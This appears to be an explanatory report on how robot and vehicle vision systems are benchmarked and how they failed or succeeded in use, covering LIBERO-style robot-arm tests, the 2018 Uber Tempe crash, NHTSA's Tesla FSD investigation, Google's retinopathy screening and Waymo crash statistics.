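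A person photographing a mug puts it in the frame and holds the camera still, whereas a camera on a robot's wrist may record the mug at the edge of the image, and the gripper may hide most of it just before the grasp. The robot's movement also blurs the image. If a robot turns at 90° per second, the image from a camera with KITTI's focal length of about 700 pixels shifts by roughly 1,100 pixels per second. At a shutter time of 1/60 of a second, this blurs everything in view by about 18 pixels, around ten times the blur of a pedestrian walking past a stationary camera 10 metres away.

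Consecutive frames are also very similar, so a detector that misses a mug in one frame will probably miss it in the next. But Sünderhauf and colleagues point out that a robot can combine evidence from many frames, move to a better viewpoint or push aside an object that blocks its view. A benchmark of separate photographs doesn't measure any of these abilities.

A robot has to act before its image is out of date. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 cm during a delay of 0.2 seconds. A mobile robot may also have to run its model on a small battery-powered computer, which can rule out the model that scores highest on a benchmark.

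Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the robot makes an error at each step with probability $e$, and it corrects an error in time with probability $r$. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability

$$P=\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^n.$$

If a robot makes an error on 1% of steps, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it never corrects itself, and 82% of the time if it corrects 80% of its errors. A test on separate images would give both robots 99% accuracy. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a failed grasp can leave the arm in a position that never occurred in training, where further errors are more likely.

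Sünderhauf and colleagues recommend testing models the way psychologists test human vision. The tester changes one property of an image in small steps, such as an object's rotation or size, and records where recognition starts to fail. In their experiments on face detection, people and models both had near-perfect benchmark scores, but people did much better on these tests. The researchers would still use ordinary datasets to train models and to screen them initially.

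### Household objects recorded by robots

In *OpenLORIS-Object*, She, Feng and colleagues (2019) used robots with depth cameras to record 121 objects from 40 classes in homes, offices and shopping malls. They varied four factors, each at three levels: the lighting (strong, normal or weak), the share of the object hidden from view (0%, 25% or 50%), its size in the image (from over 200 pixels across to under 30) and the amount of clutter around it. While varying one factor, they kept the others at the easiest level.

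They then tested nine methods for learning new conditions one after another, as a robot might after installation. For each factor, a model went through nine batches of images, three at each level of difficulty, with different views of the objects in each batch. If $R_{ij}$ is the accuracy on batch $j$ after training on batch $i$, the accuracy on batches the model has not reached yet is

$$\text{FWT}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}R_{ij},$$

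where $N$ is the number of batches. This forward transfer was only 40% to 50% across the methods and factors, and changes of light were the hardest. When the models went through all four factors in a single sequence, accuracy fell further.

The same objects appear in every batch, so unfamiliar objects can't explain the low scores. However, 9 of the 36 pairs of batches in the formula differ only in view, so the figure mixes the effects of new views and harder conditions. Most of the methods also date from 2017 or 2018, and their designers mainly wanted to stop models from forgetting what they had already learned. Retraining on all the images so far gave the best results, but the storage it needs keeps growing.

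OpenLORIS-Object has about 1.1 million images, half of them depth images, but they contain much less independent evidence than that number suggests. Each video supplies about 381 usable frames. If the correlation between a model's results on any two frames is $\rho$, then $m$ frames from one video are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. With a correlation of 0.5, 381 frames are worth about two. A developer who wants a reliable estimate for new kitchens should therefore record more kitchens, not longer videos.

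### The RoboSense challenge

The 2025 RoboSense challenge covered several kinds of robots and sensors. Kong, Xie and colleagues report in *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) that 143 teams registered for its five tracks. The table gives the final results.

| Task | Shift or difficulty | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about driving scenes | Damaged camera images | 43.5% | 61.0% |
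| Navigating around people | Moving people who block the robot's view, in simulated buildings | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Detecting objects with laser scanners | Scanners mounted in new positions | 60.5% | 78.4% |
| Finding an aerial image from a description | New places, seen from very different viewpoints | 37.3% | 49.8% |
| Detecting objects with a laser scanner on a four-legged robot | Labelled training data only from cars | 35.0% | 58.5% |

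Each track has its own scoring rule, so the rows aren't comparable. The baseline in the last row is the average of the figures Kong and colleagues give in their text for cars (28.5%) and pedestrians (41.5%). Their leaderboard lists 45.1%, but the text gives that number for cars detected from a drone, so the leaderboard figure is probably a copying error.

The winners had some weak results that their total scores don't show. In the final phase of the driving track, the winner answered every question about image damage correctly but only 53% of the multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, compared with 79% for the baseline. In the navigation track, the winning robot collided with a person in 32.4% of its runs, down from 39.2% for the baseline. The total score combines reaching the goal, taking a short route and keeping at least half a metre from people, with no separate penalty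 for collisions. A collision seems to end the run, because no team's success and collision rates add up to more than 100%. If so, a collision lowers the score about as much as failing to reach the goal.

Kong and colleagues conclude that training methods, such as adding damaged images or pretraining on more data, often helped more than changes to a model's design. The last track offers some direct evidence, as one team raised AP for cars by 14.5 points by randomly tilting the scans from cars during training to imitate the rocking of a drone or a walking robot. But the teams usually changed several things at once, so the leaderboards don't show the effect of each change. The organisers also found that geometry was a common difficulty and that good average scores could hide rare failures, and they recommend that future tests combine several shifts.

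The challenge measured how much the teams improved on the baselines, but not how much each shift reduced their performance, because the leaderboards have no scores under familiar conditions. The navigation track was the only one in which a robot moved in response to its own images, and it took place entirely in a simulator.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and output the movements of a robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced the simulated benchmark that researchers most often use to test them. It was designed to study how robots transfer knowledge from one task to the next. Its software can generate unlimited tasks, but the usual test has four sets of ten fixed tasks, which focus on new layouts, new objects, new goals and longer sequences. The test conditions closely resemble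 the training demonstrations, and many models now succeed in more than 95% of runs.

Two 2025 extensions of LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, change the scenes and instructions, and models with high LIBERO scores do worse on them. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the lighting, texture and image-noise changes from LIBERO-Plus with new camera positions. The table gives success rates for two widely used models, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$.

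| Model | New camera position | Lighting | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.3% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, also trained on LIBERO-Plus | 65.2% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 4,000 numbers adjusted | 87.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 4.7 million numbers adjusted | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.6% |

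Moving the camera did by far the most damage. Li and colleagues argue that the models still know how to carry out the tasks, but that a new viewpoint distorts the image features that guide their movements. To test this, they kept the rest of $\pi_{0.5}$ fixed and only rescaled and shifted its image features $F$:

$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its own factor. The model learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$, about 4,000 numbers in total, from one human demonstration of each task under the new conditions. This raised the success rate with new camera positions from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million numbers in the part of the model that processes images raised it to 90.8%, about the same as the 90.3% from a standard method that adjusts 467 million numbers throughout the model.

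So few adjustments leave little room for relearning 40 tasks, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation. Adapting the model on some tasks and testing it on others from the same new viewpoint would give stronger evidence. The results also depend on having a demonstration for every task, which is practical when a company installs a robot with its camera in a new but fixed place. It is much less practical if someone knocks the camera overnight, because the robot would have no demonstration from the new viewpoint.

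### Changes before and during a run

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 22 changes made before a run and 20 made while the arm is moving. The work began after models with high LIBERO scores behaved oddly. When the researchers removed the target object, the arm still made grasping movements. Its movements barely changed when they replaced the instruction with meaningless text. When they moved the object, the arm still went to the object's usual position in training. The researchers caution that this behaviour alone doesn't prove that the models memorised their movements.

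They then tested 17 models on eight LIBERO tasks, and the table gives the success rates of five. The camera and starting-state columns each cover a few of the changes made before the run.

| Model | No change | Camera and image changes | Robot's starting state or calibration | All changes before the run | All changes during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 46.3% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
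| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3% | 43.3% | 85.0% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 65.1% | 85.0% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 5.2% | 87.5% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 35.7% | 98.3% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

With no changes, FastWAM had the second-highest success rate of the 17 models, but it almost always failed after camera and image changes. LingBot-VA coped very well with changes to the robot's starting state and badly with changes to the camera. A factory that can bolt the camera in place might reasonably choose LingBot-VA, while a home robot with an adjustable camera would probably do better with MolmoAct2. The overall averages can't guide this choice, because they depend on how many changes of each kind the researchers included.

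The timing of a change also mattered. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the researchers changed the camera position before the run and 60.8% when they changed it during the run, possibly because the arm had already done part of the task by then. When they moved the object's destination instead, the robot did better if they moved it before the run (56.7%) than during it (29.2%). A test that only makes changes before the run would therefore overestimate how well this robot works in a kitchen where people move things around.

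### Repeating the same run with one change

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated kitchen task once without changes and then repeated it with one change, keeping the starting scene and the model's random numbers the same. They tested Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 on four tasks, such as washing lettuce, with 20 starting scenes each. It succeeded in 59 of 80 runs (74%) without changes. The table shows its successes out of 80 after each change.

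| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 59 | 44 | 48 |
| Light reduced to 80%, 60% or 40% | 58 | 61 | 57 |
| Robot's starting position shifted by about 2, 5 or 10 cm and turned slightly | 53 | 47 | 38 |
| Increasing blur | 44 | 18 | 0 |

Turning the camera by at most 2° changed four successes to failures and four failures to successes, so the total stayed the same. At the lowest light level, 18 runs changed outcome, although the total fell by only two. Tiny differences in the image can therefore affect whether a particular run succeeds without changing the average.

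Wang and colleagues also recorded how far the robot got before failing. Turning the camera by up to 6° and adding mild blur each reduced the total to 44. Among runs that succeeded before the change but failed after it, 19% of those with the turned camera and 36% of those with blur failed before completing the first stage. A robot that fails after turning on a tap may leave it running, so the stage of failure can matter as much as the number of failures.

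The researchers chose these four tasks from 16 because GR00T succeeded in at least 12 of 20 trial runs on each. Its total in those trial runs was also 59, so the same runs may have served as the comparison. If so, the unchanged score is probably a little too high, because lucky results helped a task qualify. The tiny losses in the lighting test suggest this effect is small. The results cover only one model because two others succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 trial runs and did not qualify for the main test.

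Lighting changes had little effect in RoboCasa-Shift or in Li and colleagues' tests, but were the hardest factor in OpenLORIS-Object. The models and tasks differ, but the cameras probably matter too. Dimming the lights in these simulators darkens the image but does not add the noise or motion blur that a real camera produces in a dim room. RoboCasa-Shift tested blur separately, and strong blur made every run fail. Its lighting results are therefore weak evidence that a robot would work at night.

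### What a high score can hide

In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues published an audit of five simulated benchmarks for robot arms. They identify four reasons why a high score may not mean a model is good at handling objects in general: the test allows a shortcut, the improvement is too small to be statistically reliable, models have overfit to the test, or some models trained on data unusually similar to the test.

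To look for shortcuts, researchers built a small model of about 90 million parameters that couldn't read instructions. In place of instructions it received only a task number, for which it learned a set of values during training. It succeeded in 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% of runs on LIBERO's four task sets. OpenVLA, a well-known model with 7 billion parameters, succeeded in 84.7%, 88.4%, 79.2% and 53.7%. The best published results were 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%.

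The result shows that a model can do very well on LIBERO without understanding language, because the same few instructions appear in training and testing. It doesn't show that the task is irrelevant, since the small model still had information identifying which task to perform. Jiang and colleagues trained the small model separately for each set and reported the best of several saved versions, which slightly inflates its scores. It did much worse on benchmarks with more varied scenes, scoring 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best model reached 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best reached 79.2%.

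On LIBERO, published averages were enough to establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claimed new records. The other improvements may still be real. Suppose two models are tested from the same 500 starting positions, and the first succeeds 490 times and the second 495 times. If the second model fails only where the first also fails, their results differ on five runs, and the second succeeds on all five. Chance would produce this about 3% of the time if the models were equally good. If the models never fail on the same run, their results differ on 15 runs, and the second succeeds on ten of them. Chance would then produce a lead at least that large about 15% of the time. The averages are the same in both cases, so Jiang and colleagues want researchers to publish the outcome of every run.

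To test for overfitting, Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions for LIBERO in the same way as the originals. Success rates changed by less than a percentage point for all three models. The official test for CALVIN, another benchmark, always starts the blocks in the same positions, although the training data has them in many places. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, the average number of tasks that X-VLA completed in a row fell from 4.17 to 3.14 out of five. Models had overfitted to a narrow set of positions, even though they had trained on a wider one.

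The fourth problem appeared on SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot set-ups in a simulator. X-VLA, trained on a broad mixture of real and simulated data, succeeded in 92 of 96 runs. Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller model for each task on 120 demonstrations recorded in the simulator, under conditions close to those of the test. Together these small models succeeded in 91 runs. The score alone can't show whether a model transferred what it had learned from real robots or was simply trained in the simulator.

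Jiang and colleagues also point out that many of the changes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus lie outside the models' training data. A lower score there may therefore reflect poor generalisation rather than overfitting to LIBERO. The distinction matters to a researcher looking for a remedy, but the drop in performance is the same for someone installing a robot with its camera at a new angle.

### Simulators and real robots

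Simulators make large, controlled tests possible. Jiang and colleagues ran each model 10,000 times to check LIBERO's starting positions, and Wang and colleagues could repeat a run with only the camera angle changed. Simulation also saves time. In an example from Sünderhauf and colleagues, a simulated arm learned to reach for a target in about 50 million steps, which took 24 hours on a group of computers. They calculated that the same training would take 53 days of continuous movement on the real arm.

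However, they found that simulated and real camera images differed noticeably even for this simple task. Simulators also use approximate models of friction and contact, so a simulated robot may succeed with a grasp that would slip in reality, or fail with one that would hold.

Li and colleagues tested their adaptation method on a real arm, which had to stack blocks, open a drawer, press a button, pick up a block and close a microwave door. They report consistent success on all five tasks from a new camera position after one demonstration, and a 90.7% success rate even when the demonstrations included awkward grasps or delays. The trials show that the method can work outside a simulator. However, they give no rates for the individual tasks, and the 90.7% is hard to interpret because they don't say how many attempts it covers.

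*ROSWORLD* reports totals for its robot trials. Its 200 attempts per set-up are enough to show that desktop tasks were much harder through a robot than through digital control of the computer, but not whether the robot arm, with 49 successes, was better than the robotic hands, with 47. Each model made only 40 attempts with the arm and 40 with the hands. At a true success rate of 50%, the result of 40 attempts typically varies by about 8 percentage points by chance.

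Reliably comparing two similar robots takes hundreds of attempts. If one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 60%, a tester needs nearly 400 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At three minutes per attempt, testing both robots takes about 40 hours for a single camera angle and lighting condition. Starting both robots from the same marked positions can reduce the number of attempts, because the tester then compares them on equally difficult runs. A simulator can also help the tester choose which conditions to try first. Based on these studies, the tester would start with a moved camera and blurred images, and would add dim light because the simulators reproduce it poorly.

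## Investigations of vision systems in use

Testers choose the conditions of a robot trial, but once a vision system is in use on roads or in clinics, investigators can also study failures that nobody planned. They can read the system's records, interview the people involved and reconstruct a crash to a fraction of a second. However, they usually do not know how often the same system worked well.

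Without that count they can't calculate how much a condition raises the risk. If $F$ is a failure and $c$ a condition such as fog, then

$$\frac{P(F\mid c)}{P(F)}=\frac{P(c\mid F)}{P(c)}.$$

Crash reports can show what share of a car's crashes happened in fog, but they rarely show what share of its driving did. Comparing the car's crash rate in fog with its average rate requires both figures. Suppose 30% of its crashes happen in fog. If fog makes up 1% of its driving, its crash rate in fog is 30 times its average rate. If fog makes up 30% of its driving, the two rates are the same.

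### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. It approached at about 72 km/h on a dry, lit road, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

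The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. When the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

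| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
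| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was crossing the road the whole time. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person moves about 5 metres between the second row of the table and the row for 1.5 seconds, so the discarded positions would have shown the sideways movement clearly.

The software never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that the person would cross the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it did not assign them the goal of reaching the other side. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only if the person's classification stayed the same for long enough.

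Uber designed its software on the assumption that every object fits one class, stays in that class over time and moves as that class usually does. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like two of the classes. Researchers who run open-set tests want models to report unfamiliar objects as unknown, and Uber's software did so several times before the crash. This did not help, because the software then treated the unknown object as stationary.

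### Why the car did not stop

A correct prediction could have prevented the crash even 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first assigned the label "bicycle". About 48 metres remained, and the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 metres remained.

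Uber's rules for emergency braking made the outcome worse. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, without alerting the operator. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was still moving at 63 km/h when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

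The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The factory system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the factory system in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. It avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

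The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. In a test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres before the impact point. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

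Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on a person to correct it, which is a good argument against treating the Tempe crash as simply a failure of machine vision. But the operator's distraction explains only why nobody corrected the wrong prediction, and the class labels still help explain the prediction itself. Fixing any one of several faults might have saved the pedestrian, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame.

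Uber also re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By then Uber had changed several parts of the software, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the pedestrian's earlier positions would have helped on its own.

A benchmark of separate images could have revealed that a classifier confuses people pushing bicycles with vehicles, but not that a car's software discards their past movement each time it reclassifies them. Tracking benchmarks of the time, including KITTI's, came closer to testing for this fault because they penalised methods that lost an object's identity between frames, but they did not test path prediction or braking.

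A trial on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle would have been more direct. Uber already used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, a hazard that the software's designers had left out. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

Ordinary driving had given little warning. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did a test car hit a pedestrian.

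### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In Tempe, the laser scanner detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, but the pedestrian became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone, so it has no other kind of sensor to use when the image is poor.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone, according to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA wanted to know whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately,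 whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla's software updates had changed.

Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the camera images were too poor. In its summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA counts nine incidents, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

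Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025 Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Using the sensor's signal more directly could preserve detail that normal image processing discards, but it can't recover detail from saturated pixels or remove fog between the camera and the car ahead.

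In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, without yet deciding whether the cars have a defect. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the analysis as a required step before a recall.

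Investigators are examining the assumption that Tesla's cameras supply a usable image, or that the software detects the problem in time when they don't. Benchmarks could have tested part of this assumption before the fatal crash. WildDash had included overexposed images, and images on which a model should withhold a prediction, since 2018. But its images don't come from Tesla's cameras, and a score on still images can't show whether a driver gets a warning early enough to brake.

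People also crash in fog and glare, and FSD requires a driver to supervise it, so the crashes may reflect difficult conditions and inattentive drivers more than poor software. The nine incidents aren't enough to determine this, because NHTSA looked specifically for crashes in poor visibility and gives no figure for the miles FSD drove in such conditions. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The evidence about warnings is stronger, because an alert immediately before a crash is too late whether or not FSD crashes more often than people do.

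### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's screening model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, rejected images that weren't good enough. In Thai clinics, it rejected so many that this became a problem.

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, and results can take up to ten weeks. Google's model was meant to give an answer within ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the national programme's graders on Thai images, and the model's accuracy looked excellent. It flagged 96.8% of images with at least moderate retinopathy (its sensitivity) and cleared 95.6% of the others (its specificity). The graders' figures were 73.4% and 98.0%.

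Those figures cover only images that both the model and the grader considered good enough to assess. The researchers excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) and acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's performance. The ground truth may also have made both the model and the graders look more accurate than they were, because specialists re-examined mainly the images on which the model and the grader disagreed. After estimating the errors in the remaining images, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 86.2% for the model and 61.1% for the graders.

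For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses over eight months in eleven clinics using Google's deep learning model. The model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, while the model was trained on high-quality scans.

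If disease is as common in rejected images as in accepted ones, a model with 96.8% sensitivity that rejects a fifth of images identifies at most about 77% of the diseased ones itself. Patients with rejected images weren't necessarily missed, because the clinics referred them to a specialist. But this meant a second trip on another day, sometimes for patients whose scans looked healthy to the nurse. The team changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

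Some delays came from slow uploads rather than the vision system. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

The researchers calculated the 2019 accuracy figures as if every patient would have a usable photograph. They could have seen a warning of this problem in the same dataset by counting each unusable image as a case without an answer. They could not have learned from it about the slow uploads or the cost of a second trip.

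The camera operators may have mattered more than the model. The Hospitalist, a US medical news outlet, reports on an American study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable. Medical assistants took those photographs, and eye clinics with a trained photographer produced more gradable ones. The model's quality threshold wasn't obviously too strict. When the model and Thai graders differed in 2019 on whether an image was usable, specialists agreed with the model's assessment 71% of the time. Better training and lighting might therefore have helped more than lowering the threshold.

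Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a trial of the model's performance, probably the one that Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. That trial covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who checked the same images. Its accuracy therefore remained high in clinics, even though getting a usable image to it was often difficult.

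Accurate results don't guarantee better health. Yuan and Lee's comment on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), points out that the trial did not prove that instant results make patients more likely to attend a referral. Patients who seek treatment may also find no specialist available.

Google's algorithm has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked its results on a random sample of 4,537 of them. The algorithm's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. Random sampling from actual use avoids the selection problem that Goldman and Tsotsos found in most test sets, so these results are good evidence of how the algorithm performs in the programme's clinics.

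### Crash rates of a driverless service

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, publishes its mileage as well as its crashes, so its figures also cover uneventful driving, which crash investigations leave out. Its cars combine cameras, radar and laser scanners and operate only in chosen areas. By the end of June 2026, they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.

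| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,030 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The last row is the least precise because it includes only three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

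These results are strong evidence that a system with several kinds of sensor and a limited operating area can drive safely. They don't show how much of the safety comes from vision, because Waymo's software also removes the risk of a driver who is drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and it may drive more cautiously. Several sensors and a limited area aren't enough to make a system safe. Uber's car in Tempe also had cameras, radar and a laser scanner, and its software could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance.

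The totals also depend on where the cars drive. Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of the miles, and snow is rare in all three, so the figures are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a city with long winters.
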